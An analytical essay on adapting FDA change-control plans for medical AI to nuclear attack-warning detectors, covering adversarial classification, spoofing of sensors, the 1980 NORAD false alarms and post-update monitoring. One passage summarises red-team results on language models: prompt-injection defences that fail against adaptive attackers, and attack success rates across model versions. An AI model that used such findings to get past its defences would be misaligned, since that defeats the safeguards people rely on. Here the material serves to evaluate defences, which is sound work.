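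Researchers in such a study can look for more patients. Suppose a disease strikes one person in a million each year, which means about 300 new cases a year in a country of 300 million. Hospitals that pooled all their records could collect 1,860 patients in a little over six years. If the researchers ran both versions of the software on the same patients and the versions disagreed on 2% of them, the study would need only 390 patients, which would take about 16 months to collect. Including hospitals in other countries could shorten the wait further.

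Stark and colleagues describe a way to correct a poor estimate partway through the study. Researchers check how common the disease is among the participants and how often the two tests disagree. Because they don't look at which test is doing better, they can recruit more patients without biasing the result.

The developers of an attack detector can't get cases by pooling data with other countries, because no country's warning sensors have recorded a nuclear missile attack. They could add conventional attacks, as a medical researcher might add patients with a related disease, but they would have to assume that a nuclear attack would look similar. They also can't expect to collect cases by waiting, as rare-disease researchers can, because governments keep nuclear forces and warning systems largely to prevent such an attack.

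## What changes when an adversary responds to the detector?

The formulas for sample sizes and waiting times treat attacks as chance events, which is a reasonable way to treat illness. A PCCP relies on nobody tailoring those events to the detector. But a government planning a missile attack would choose its form and timing, and could make both choices with the other side's detector in mind.

### Drift that ignores the model

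Medical software also has to cope with a changing world. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, or the alerts may have been right but too numerous for overstretched staff. In either case, the virus would have spread the same way if the hospital had used different software.

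A predetermined change control plan can deal with drift caused by changes in patients, a new scanner or a hospital in a different city, because releasing a retrained model doesn't change what the next patient looks like.

Spam filters have a harder problem because spammers adapt to them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their emails and break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. When engineers adapted the filters to these tricks, spammers invented new ones. Existing methods for handling drift did not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself". Dalvi and colleagues found similar arms races in fraud detection and in aerial surveillance, where people camouflage targets with increasing skill.

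### Classification as a game

Dalvi and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary starts with an email that the filter would catch. Every change has a cost, because a spammer who removes too many words no longer sells anything. Adversary finds the cheapest set of changes that gets the email through, and makes them only if they cost less than the email would earn. Classifier then works out which innocent-looking emails could be spam that was worth disguising, and adjusts the filter. In tests on spam, a filter adjusted this way could do much better than an ordinary one. The calculation assumes that each player knows the other's costs and gains. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely, but think a rough guess is usually possible.

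*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which the first player, Jury, publishes a rule and the second, Contestant, responds to it. For example, a school might admit pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because studies link this number to success at school. Parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with unread books, and once they do, the number is no longer a good predictor.

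Jury therefore needs a rule that stays accurate after Contestant makes its best response. If the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, such as the price of the extra books, Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method that gets close to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

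### An update that is better on average

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects acceptance criteria. Engineers run the old and new versions of a detector on recordings of 1,000 launches of three types, A, B and C. Types B and C cost the opponent more than type A, perhaps because they need rarer equipment. The opponent values an undetected launch at 100 points, so its payoff is 100 times the chance of a miss, minus the extra cost.

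| Launch type | Recordings | Old version misses | New version misses | Extra cost | Payoff against old | Payoff against new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 5% | 3% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 5% | 5% | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| C | 20 | 10% | 60% | 30 | −20 | 30 |

The old version misses 51 of the 1,000 launches and the new one misses 43, so sensitivity rises from 94.9% to 95.7%. If the two versions disagree on as few launches as is possible with these totals, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.8. The update easily passes a test with a two-point non-inferiority margin.

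The opponent's best choice against the old version is type A, and the detector misses 5% of those launches. The update makes type C the best choice, and the new version misses 60% of those. The update made the detector slightly better on the launches in the archive but far worse on the type the opponent would now choose. Type C was rare in the archive partly because the old detector made it a poor choice.

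The FDA partly addresses this problem by asking manufacturers which high-risk groups they will evaluate separately and which "challenging cases" they will test. Engineers who evaluated type C separately would see its detections fall from 18 of 20 to 8 of 20, and would stop the update. But they would have to know in advance that type C needs its own category. Developers of medical devices can often choose categories by asking which patients are numerous or especially vulnerable. In attack warning, an opponent looks for a category the engineers missed, and may choose a kind of launch for which they have no recordings.

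### Retraining on data that respond

A modification protocol can make drift the trigger for retraining, but when the data respond to the model, retraining can cause more drift. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the result, the new model changes borrowers' behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Without these conditions, it may never settle.

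An opponent who always picks the best option can easily break the condition about small changes. In the example above, type C becomes the best choice once the detector misses more than 33% of such launches. An update that raised that miss rate from 32% to 34% would move all the opponent's launches from type A to type C. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, draws the same distinction between performative prediction, which assumes that people adapt smoothly, and the game models, which start from what those people want. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been in use, but an opponent who is still studying the detector may respond differently next year.

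Moritz Hardt, who worked on both theories, has since shown in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) that retraining can settle down even when the model strongly influences the outcome. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. For example, if a website is predicting how long people will watch a video, the video's quality doesn't depend on the prediction. Suppose quality contributes 1 to viewing time, and the website's promotion of the video adds three times the last model's prediction. Starting from zero, successive models predict 1, then 4, then 13, and the predictions keep growing. If the developers add a penalty for large predictions that divides each new one by six, the sequence becomes 0.17, 0.25, 0.29 and so on, approaching 0.33. These predictions are too low, but they remain proportional to quality.

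Launch detection may have a stable part of this kind, since a missile's motor gives off heat whatever software is used to detect it. Attack assessment depends on intent, and it's much less clear what in the sensor data would remain stable if an opponent wanted to conceal that intent. Hardt's proof also allows the model to change how often each kind of input appears, but not to introduce kinds that could never have appeared before, as a new form of attack would.

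Both theories are about repeated retraining, in which the developers see how people responded to the last model. A spammer's new trick, for example, turns up in the next day's email. But a government that had found a weakness in a warning detector would have a strong reason to save it for a real attack, so no drift would appear in the recordings and nothing would trigger retraining. An opponent also supplies some of the data, because it decides which missiles to test where satellites can see them. It could influence a retrained model through these choices, or by tampering with the training data directly.

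### What a plan gives away

If the Space Force published the kind of summary that the FDA recommends for medical plans, an adversary would learn which false alarms trouble a warning detector's operators and how much sensitivity they would give up to eliminate them.

The military can classify the plan, which removes most of the problem because a PCCP works as long as its reviewers can read it. But outside experts then can't look for mistakes that an opponent might find.

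But keeping the detector classified doesn't make it safe from an opponent who can only guess. Suppose the opponent in the example thinks there is a 50% chance that the update has the weakness in type C. Its expected payoff is then 5 for type C and 4 for type A, so it would choose type C. Lowd and Meek similarly argue in *Adversarial Learning* that spammers don't need perfect knowledge of a filter, only enough to get past it. Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. The Soviet leadership, for example, knew about the American false alert of November 1979 within five days.

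Hiding a decision rule can increase mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error from hiding a rule instead of publishing it, and gives a condition under which hiding the rule always adds error. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see this year's admission rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. A university that publishes its rule can predict how applicants will respond and allow for it, but when they respond to a mistaken picture of a hidden rule, it is harder to tell strong candidates from weak ones. When each older rule counts 90% as much as the one after it, the guaranteed limit on the university's mistakes can be about ten times higher than with a public rule.

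Shao and colleagues' result undermines the idea that a hidden detector needs less testing against opponents than a public one, but it does not mean the Space Force should publish its detector. In their model, the university learns the truth about every applicant and can correct its rule many times, while a warning system might face a nuclear attack only once. Still, complete secrecy would be odd for a system that is supposed to deter. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prove It Before You Use It* that adversaries have to believe the United States would detect a first strike.

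### Provoking a false alarm

Falcone and colleagues describe two ways to spoof early warning by inserting false data: hiding real missiles and creating signals of missiles that don't exist. They think a major nuclear power is more likely to hide missiles, to leave Washington less time to decide. Faking an attack would appeal more to a weaker state or a terrorist group that wanted to start a war between other countries.

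The original game doesn't cover this second kind of deception because Dalvi and colleagues assume that Adversary can disguise spam but can't alter innocent emails. That assumption is sensible for spam filters, since spammers gain nothing when a filter blocks a legitimate email. A warning detector may face some opponents who want it to miss a real attack and others who want it to report a false one. If developers make it more cautious about reporting attacks so that it resists fake ones, they may make a real one easier to hide.

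Deliberate false alarms also undermine any estimate based on years without a false alarm. A detector could go 300 years without a false attack verdict and then give one on the first day somebody tried to cause one. That person would probably choose a crisis, when officers are most ready to believe a warning. In the earlier example of a crisis week with a 1% chance of attack, an attack verdict was about 84% likely to be true. If there is also a 1% chance that someone successfully fakes an attack that week, the figure falls to about 45%. Officers cannot use an archive of past launches to determine whether 1% is the right estimate for the chance of a successful fake.

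Dual phenomenology still helps, because an opponent has to deceive two kinds of sensor instead of one. But an opponent would try to make both go wrong together, so nobody could treat their errors as independent. Dual phenomenology also helps only if the false data enter before officers compare the sensors, unlike the exercise data of November 1979.

Some people who launch rockets want the people watching to identify them correctly. Hardt and colleagues note that a good student and a good college both gain when the college recognises the student's ability, so the players in their game have some interests in common. Similarly, the Norwegian scientists and the Russian radar operators in 1995 both had an interest in the rocket being identified correctly, and the scientists had announced their launch. A detector's developers can use such notices if they also consider who might send a false one.

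### Adversaries in medicine

People have reasons to deceive medical software too. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three models of the kind then in use to detect collapsed lungs, skin cancer and eye damage from diabetes. They made all three give wrong answers by altering the images, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, both with and without access to the model's internal workings.

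The motive for attacking medical software would often be money. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already "upcode", choosing whichever diagnosis codes bring the highest payment, and insurers spend millions trying to catch them. A company running a drug trial might want to skew the results of software that measures whether patients improved. Specialists disagree about borderline images, so even an expert reviewer might not notice a manipulated one. In a later article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and Ito suggest that regulators assess how well such devices resist attack.

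Fraud does make a PCCP weaker than it looks for any medical software that decides who gets paid. But fraud differs from nuclear attack in ways that matter for updates. Fraud is profitable mainly when repeated, so an insurer can compare thousands of claims, notice a pattern and recover some of its losses. The adversary is also usually separate from the illness. A tumour does not change to evade a scan, and most patients want the right diagnosis. In attack warning, the government that might deceive the detector would also launch the missiles.

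The FDA asks about controls against data tampering, but these would not be enough for nuclear attack warning, because an adversary government could change its own missiles or plans without touching the data.

Speed is a better argument for the medical scheme. Finlayson and colleagues warn that weaknesses in medical software may last for years because hospitals are slow to update. In 2013, most US hospitals still classified diseases with a coding system published in 1978. If testers find a weakness in a warning detector, a long approval process gives the opponent time to find it too before it is fixed. A plan that allowed quick repairs would be useful, though developers could describe an unknown trick in advance only in very general terms.

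### Testing against the best response

Developers could include an opponent in the test. They would pay a team to search for inputs that defeat an update, as well as running the update on recordings, and the acceptance criterion would apply to the worst result the team could produce. This is much closer to the games of Dalvi and Hardt than a test on average cases is, and researchers have learned a good deal about how to do it.

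Many defences for image classifiers seemed strong until somebody tried a better attack, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts. Some had left the weaknesses in place and only made them harder for the usual attacks to find. In 2020, researchers introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of varied attacks that made results more reliable and easier to compare.

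Chatbots and other language models have revived the problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the common practice of testing defences on a fixed list of old attacks, which makes robust defences look easier to build than they are. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats such tests as a useful baseline but says they can overestimate security. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares seven defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Several that did well against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time once the attacker could see the results and try again.

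A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against its successor, Fable 5. Against Fable 5.1, a minor update, they succeeded 8.19% of the time, partly because it answered more of the test prompts in general (76.4%, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5). The study recommends a separate adversarial test for every version and every category of harm. A PCCP could require this, but developers would need to search for new attacks each time, because rerunning the attacks that failed against the last version would be another fixed test.

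A chatbot's user can type anything, but an attacker has less freedom to disguise a missile, which needs a hot motor and has to follow the laws of physics. A chatbot's attacker can also send thousands of messages and read every reply, whereas a foreign government can't normally see what a warning detector reports. The failure rates for language models therefore probably overstate the danger for launch detection. These differences are less reassuring about attack assessment, where the opponent can vary the timing, scale and apparent purpose of a launch without changing the missile.

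Even a very good search for weaknesses can't give the kind of guarantee that a random sample gives. Developers can calculate a lower limit for a detector's sensitivity if it recognises 29 out of 29 randomly chosen attacks, but if a team searches for a month and finds no weakness, they know only that this team didn't find one in that time. Random tests are worse than searches at finding rare weaknesses, however. If one launch in 10,000 has a combination of features that the detector always misses, a test on 1,000 random launches has less than a 10% chance of including one of them, but an opponent needs to find that combination only once.

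Developers can sometimes prove more if they first define what the opponent can do. Hardt and colleagues can guarantee near-optimal accuracy in some games because Jury knows what each change costs Contestant. A warning programme could similarly list an enemy's options, estimate their costs and test an update against the best response on the list. The result would hold only to the extent that the list was right. The list would have to come from intelligence, which Falcone and colleagues describe as fallible. They add that adversaries have an incentive to hide their cyber capabilities until they are ready to use them.

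## What can monitoring reveal after an update?

Testing before release won't catch every bad update, so a PCCP also relies on monitoring afterwards. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor a device's safety and performance as they make the planned changes. It asks how they will detect a loss of performance in one group of patients, and what they will do if a new version causes more adverse events than earlier ones did. It also asks how they will track misdiagnoses, which don't always count as adverse events.

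The FDA asks whether a manufacturer that still has data from earlier patients will run that data through the new version and tell people when a result changes enough to matter. It also asks about rollback criteria, "if applicable", but leaves the thresholds to the manufacturer. *AEGIS* notes that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger a rollback, or how much performance a device may lose before it is rolled back.

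This monitoring depends on someone eventually finding out whether the device was right. The operators of a warning system usually find out when it has raised a false alarm.

### Three false alarms in ten days

On 28 May 1980, the warning display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody had time to react, but NORAD began a technical investigation, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the Secretary of Defense to President Carter.

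In the early hours of 3 June, the same display showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command had ordered its bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Its officers called NORAD, where the screens showed nothing. About ten minutes later, false missiles also appeared at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where the display soon showed 220 as having already landed.

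Officers at all the command posts quickly concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't fit the pattern of an attack, and they differed between command posts. The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Hart and Goldwater describe how such a conference also set other procedures in motion. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

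Engineers then added a software trap meant to recognise the error if it came back. To find the cause, NORAD also ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June. On 6 June the fault returned, the trap failed to stop it, and false missiles appeared again at the other command posts. The crews started their engines a second time, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD was again looking for a fault on live equipment because its separate test facility did not open until September.

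The cause was a single faulty chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's warnings into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its officers could not see what they were sending.

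Four organisations investigated whether tarnish on the chip's pins had caused the fault, and all four ruled it out. The Air Force checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected several kinds of error. NORAD took the missile counts out of its routine messages, added codes to detect messages that had changed in transit, and gave its officers a display of what they were transmitting. The command posts also kept voice lines open to identify false displays quickly.

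Before June, NORAD had kept no records of false data from computers and communication equipment, although its spokesmen thought this happened two or three times a year. Without records, nobody could have told whether a software update had made such errors more common. But this was easy to correct, because each error appeared on a screen in front of people who could write it down.

Monitoring can reveal within weeks that an update has made alarms more frequent. US command posts held 78 conferences about possible threats in 1979, or six or seven in an average month. If an update doubled the rate, they would hold about 13 a month. At the old rate, a month with 13 or more would occur by chance only about once in 60 months, so operators would have good reason to restore the old version.

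### Two detectors over 20 peaceful years

Peacetime monitoring can reveal an attack detector's false alarms, but it can't show how often the detector would catch or miss a real attack. Launch detection can be checked for both false alarms and misses, because other records can reveal a launch that the detector missed.

Suppose two attack detectors each run for 20 peaceful years. Detector A gives 20 false alarms and would catch 99% of attacks. Detector B gives 10 false alarms and would catch 50%. Anyone who compared only the logs would prefer B, and the logs are some evidence that B is less prone to false alarms. If the two were equally prone and the alarms were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in ten.

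The sensitivities of 99% and 50% don't appear in the logs at all, and another 20 peaceful years wouldn't reveal them.

B might still be the better choice. If attacks happen once in 1,000 years on average, as in the earlier example, the chance of an attack within 20 years is about 2%. Choosing B therefore adds about a 1% chance of missing an attack that A would have caught, but avoids ten false alarms. If a missed attack and a war started by mistake are equally bad, B is better when each false alarm has more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war. A government whose submarines could retaliate after an attack might accept B even if that chance were lower. But officials can make this choice deliberately only if they know that B misses half of all attacks, and they can't learn that from the logs.

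They could at least be suspicious of an unexplained fall in false alarms, because the developers may have traded sensitivity for it.

The same problem affects the people who respond to the detector. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper dated 13 June, describes a new rule that the command would wait until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or until data arrived directly from the sensors. This rule would have kept the crews in their barracks on both 3 and 6 June, but it might also use up some of the few minutes the bombers have to escape a real attack. An exercise could measure how long the extra check takes when everything works, but not how long it would take if the first missiles had cut some of the lines.

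Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers who had dealt so well with erroneous data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. The Secretary of Defense told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one. Peacetime records can't show whether officers would recognise a real attack, either. Officers who had become too sceptical would have a better record than before, because they would send fewer crews to their aircraft for nothing.

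### Small losses that add up

Suppose the developers release two updates a year, roughly the pace SciTec planned, and judge each one by the false alarm logs. Each update reduces false alarms by 10% and sensitivity to attacks by 2%, both relative to their current values, but nobody notices the loss of sensitivity. After ten years, false alarms have fallen by 88% and sensitivity has fallen from 99% to 66%. Judging by the logs, the developers would consider all 20 updates successful and see no sign of trouble.

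If even a careful team trains ten versions of a detector and releases the one with the fewest false alarms, that version may be better at recognising harmless events, or it may only be slower to report anything. The team can't tell which if it looks only at false alarms.

Drug researchers call a similar problem "bio-creep". If each new drug can be slightly worse than the last, a series of acceptable drugs can end with a poor one. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this for medical software. They measured sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people the software correctly clears). An update had to be better than the last version on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

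In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the manufacturer alternated which measure it lowered. After two updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower than at the start, even though either update alone might look like a reasonable trade. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, the software got steadily worse on both measures.

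Comparing every update with the original version prevents that decline but allows another. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. A rule that compared updates only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because an update could lose years of improvement and still match the first version. Feng and colleagues designed two stricter rules, under which an update has to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. These controlled the decline in the first simulation, but in the second, the simple comparison with the last version gave the highest average performance.

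The FDA's two comparisons, with the original device and with the latest version, guard against the worst of both problems. Developers of a warning detector could copy this by running each update and the original on the same simulated attacks. In the example with 20 updates, the second update would be almost four points below the original, so a limit of two points below the original would stop it. This safeguard would be worthwhile, but it would only protect against losses on the kinds of attack in the simulation.

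The medical rules work because each new batch of patients includes some who have the disease. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), presents a method for conditions that change over time. The method can decline to give an answer when the available models look unreliable, which keeps the average error within a limit. It assumes that every batch of monitoring data comes with correct labels and that the data change only by a limited amount from one period to the next. Peacetime warning data meet the first assumption, but every label is "no attack", so they can't show whether an updated system would detect a real attack. On the first day of a nuclear war, the data would change by more than the second assumption allows.

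### Going back to the old version

NORAD carried out something like a rollback in June 1980. After the second alert, it switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software while engineers worked on the main system. The switch took the faulty equipment out of use before anyone had done anything irreversible. But according to the Department of Defense, NORAD also lost some of the displays its staff used for detailed attack assessment. There was no attack in the following weeks, so nobody could learn from that period how much the missing displays would have mattered in one.

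When a hospital restores the old version of a patient monitor's software, it helps later patients, perhaps thousands of them, but not those whose emergencies the new version missed. An attack detector might have no second case. If it missed an intercontinental attack and no other sensor or officer caught the mistake, people would learn of the attack from the explosions, half an hour or less after the launch. If the computers and their operators survived, restoring the old software might help with a later wave of missiles.

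Some responses to a false alarm can be reversed. In June 1980 the bomber crews shut down their engines, and even bombers in the air can turn back. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled, so if a President launched them because of a false warning, restoring the old detector before they landed would not stop them. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because senior civilian and military leaders controlled many steps between starting the engines and attacking. Those steps made the errors reversible, and a faster rollback would not have replaced them.

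### Medicine's own monitoring

Defenders of PCCPs could reply that medicine doesn't monitor its devices well either, and the evidence largely supports them. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied the FDA's main database of adverse events and linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. The other devices may have worked well, or their makers and users may have reported less. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database because it doesn't record how often people used each device.

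None of the reports gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two of them recorded deaths, but in both cases the text indicated that the device was not responsible.

Some failures don't fit the reporting system. Babic and colleagues describe a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The model is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves a malfunction, since an 80% chance of illness leaves a 20% chance of health. Gradual drift is invisible in individual results for the same reason. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, which leaves nothing to report.

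There is also little evidence on whether patients benefit. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or serious illness. The search may have missed some trials because it relied on links in the FDA's summaries. Patient outcomes are also a stricter test than accuracy, since a correct diagnosis doesn't always help the patient.

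Manufacturers can take a long time to recall a device after it is authorised. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This suggests that better testing prevents some recalls, but the gap shrank and became uncertain once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices.

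Treatment can also hide whether an alert was right. Feng and colleagues note that the results of a blood test for cancer may change what patients and doctors do, so that the true answer can no longer be measured. Suppose an intensive-care monitor sounds an alarm for 100 patients, of whom 60 would become unstable without help. Staff treat them all and prevent 40 of these emergencies. The hospital's records now show 20 correct alarms and 80 false ones, although only 40 were false. If the manufacturer retrains the monitor's model on these records, it may stop sounding alarms for the kind of patients who benefit most from them.

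Attack warning has an advantage in this one respect. Sending bombers into the air doesn't stop missiles already in flight, so the response to a correct warning would rarely hide that it was correct.

### Which gaps could better records fill?

Most of medicine's monitoring failures come from not collecting information that exists. The FDA could require complete reports and ask manufacturers how often people use each device. Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports on changes to the training data, the conditions of use and performance. A manufacturer that compared its predictions with diagnoses every quarter would soon notice if its model gave everyone an 80% chance of disease. Trials of patient outcomes take time and money, but there are plenty of patients to study.

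The effect of treatment is harder to remove. A hospital can run a model silently for a trial period so that its alarms don't influence care. But once doctors have good reason to think the alarms save lives, they can't easily justify keeping them silent. Researchers can then compare similar hospitals with and without the model, though this gives a less certain answer.

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much medicine can learn even when monitoring has been poor. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a finding that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. This was a very bad result for software already in wide use, and hospitals should have had it sooner. But researchers could still calculate the miss rate because patients developed sepsis whether or not the model flagged them, and hospitals recorded the cases.

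A single miss can come to light in the same way. Babic and colleagues describe a patient who had a negative result from a heart analysis in January 2019 and later developed serious chest pain. Another scan showed that the first result was wrong, and the company traced the mistake to one of its analysts. Patients whose illness was missed often return to a doctor. But an attack detector that gives no warning in peacetime is correct, and nothing happens later to show whether it would have missed an attack.

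Better records would have helped NORAD before 1980. They can still help engineers find missed launches and compare false alarm rates between versions, but engineers can't use them to measure how a version performs during an attack unless one has happened.

Engineers can monitor the data going into a detector without knowing any outcomes. *AEGIS* describes one such drift check, which its developers tested on patients from two hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, the check flagged every batch from the second hospital as different and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. Operators of a warning system could use a similar check to notice a failing sensor, or a new satellite whose data differ from the training data.

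However, the check covers only changes in the inputs, and the detector's answers can become wrong while the inputs look normal. A large nuclear attack would also produce the most unusual data the sensors had ever recorded. If engineers set the system to discount or replace a detector whenever its inputs became unusual enough, the system might do so in the first minutes of a real attack.

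## Which changes could still be approved in advance, and what should govern the rest?

Engineers can measure how well an update detects launches, but not how well it would recognise a nuclear attack. A PCCP for a warning detector could therefore cover some changes and not others. Imagine a detector with two parts. One reports launches from infrared satellite data, and the other decides whether those launches are an attack on the country. Its developers want advance permission for four changes:

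- replacing an old satellite's sensor with a new one of the same type
- retraining the launch detector so that it stops reporting sunlight on high cloud
- adding a new type of missile
- calling launches an attack when two missiles are heading for the country, instead of five.

### Filling in the plan

The table is a short draft in the FDA's format, with invented numbers. "Complete" means the developers could fill in the field and use it with real records. "Simulation" means they would have to rely on simulated attacks, and "blank" means they have no evidence to put there.

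| Field | Draft entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Title and version | Detector change plan, version 1.0 | Complete |
| Planned changes | The four above, in at most two releases a year | Complete |
| Correct answers for launches | Launch notices, radar tracks and impact sites, gathered without the detector | Complete |
| Correct answers for attacks | Labels from the people who design the simulated attacks | Simulation |
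| Trigger for retraining | A new sensor, a new missile, or 20 false reports a month from one natural cause | Complete |
| Limit on missed launches | At most two points less sensitive than the original and latest versions, for each launch type | Complete for types with enough recordings |
| Limit on missed attacks | The same margin | Simulation |
| Sensitivity to a real attack | | Blank |
| Limit on false launch reports | No increase per month | Complete |
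| False attack verdicts in testing | None on any recorded launch | Complete |
| False attack verdicts per century in service | | Blank |
| Monitoring for missed launches | Monthly comparison with independent records | Complete |
| Monitoring for missed attacks | | Blank |
| Rollback | Restore the old version if possible-threat reports double in a month | Complete for false alarms only |

Most of the plan is complete, but the blanks concern a real attack. Developers might fill them with simulation results, but "not measured" would be more useful. If a detector recognised 99% of simulated attacks and developers entered 99% as its sensitivity to a real attack, a general reading the plan years later could easily mistake that figure for a measurement.

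Reviewers can still approve part of a plan that has blank fields. The FDA recommends a traceability table, which links each change to its own data, retraining method, test and update procedure. Reviewers can use this table to remove any change that depends on a blank field and approve the others.

### Which of the four changes could pass?

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the replacement sensor case. Software analyses photographs of skin lesions, and its plan allows new smartphones and tablets if their cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer can add two such phones without a new submission, but would need one to use a thermal camera. A warning detector's plan could similarly specify the new sensor's wavelengths, resolution, noise and refresh rate. It should also specify the orbit, because the Soviet false alarm of 1983 depended on the angle between the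 Sun, the satellite and the missile fields, and the same sensor in another orbit would be prone to false alarms at different angles.

Both satellites would then need to watch the same launches before the old one retired. If the detector's results differed between the two sensors on 4% of launches, engineers would need about 785 launches to rule out a two-percentage-point loss of sensitivity, by the formula used earlier for paired tests. If both satellites could see four launches a day, that would take a little over six months. Reviewers could approve the change in advance under these conditions.

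Retraining the detector to ignore sunlit cloud is much like retraining the FDA's intensive-care monitor to reduce false alarms. If cloud causes 40 false reports a month and the new version halves them, engineers could show the improvement with about five weeks of recordings for each version, but they should use a full year of recordings because the Sun's angle changes with the seasons.

The main danger is that the new version will also ignore real missiles that rise in front of bright cloud. The archive may contain few such launches. Engineers could create more examples by adding recorded missile plumes to recorded cloud scenes, and check these composites against the few real ones. The plan would need a separate limit on missed launches in these conditions, since an opponent can calculate when sunlight will interfere most with detection. It could also require the detector to keep rejected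 signals on the operators' screens, marked as probable sunlight. Reviewers could approve this change in advance too.

The new missile is a harder case, because engineers can only estimate its heat signature until it flies. Even if the detector finds it on all of its first three test flights, engineers can be 95% confident only that sensitivity is above 37%. Showing a sensitivity above 90% with the same confidence would take 29 straight detections, or almost ten years at three flights a year.

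Withholding the update for ten years would be unwise. Reviewers could approve in advance the release of a version trained on the new missile, as long as it did no worse on older missiles, but not a claim that it reliably recognises the new one. Operators would receive the update with a note of how many real launches supported it.

The new attack rule should not be in the plan. Engineers could replay old alarms and count the false verdicts that a two-missile rule would add, but they couldn't count the real attacks it would catch that the five-missile rule would miss. In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays trains a model on the same images to find collapsed lungs. The manufacturer needs a new submission even though the model is equally accurate. That submission can include results from patients with collapsed lungs, but the developers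 of an attack rule would have no results from real attacks to submit, however long the review took. Test results also can't settle how many false alarms a country should accept to reduce the risk of missing an attack, which is a policy choice for its political leaders.

### What carries over from medicine

Several parts of a PCCP, including version control, work without any data on attacks because they control what the developers do. The FDA cites the plan's title and version number in the letter authorising a device, and asks manufacturers how users will see which version of the software produced a result. Officers in a warning conference would also need to see the version. In June 1980, officers recognised false data partly because the command posts' displays disagreed. If two command posts ran different versions of a detector, their displays might disagree even when the data were good.

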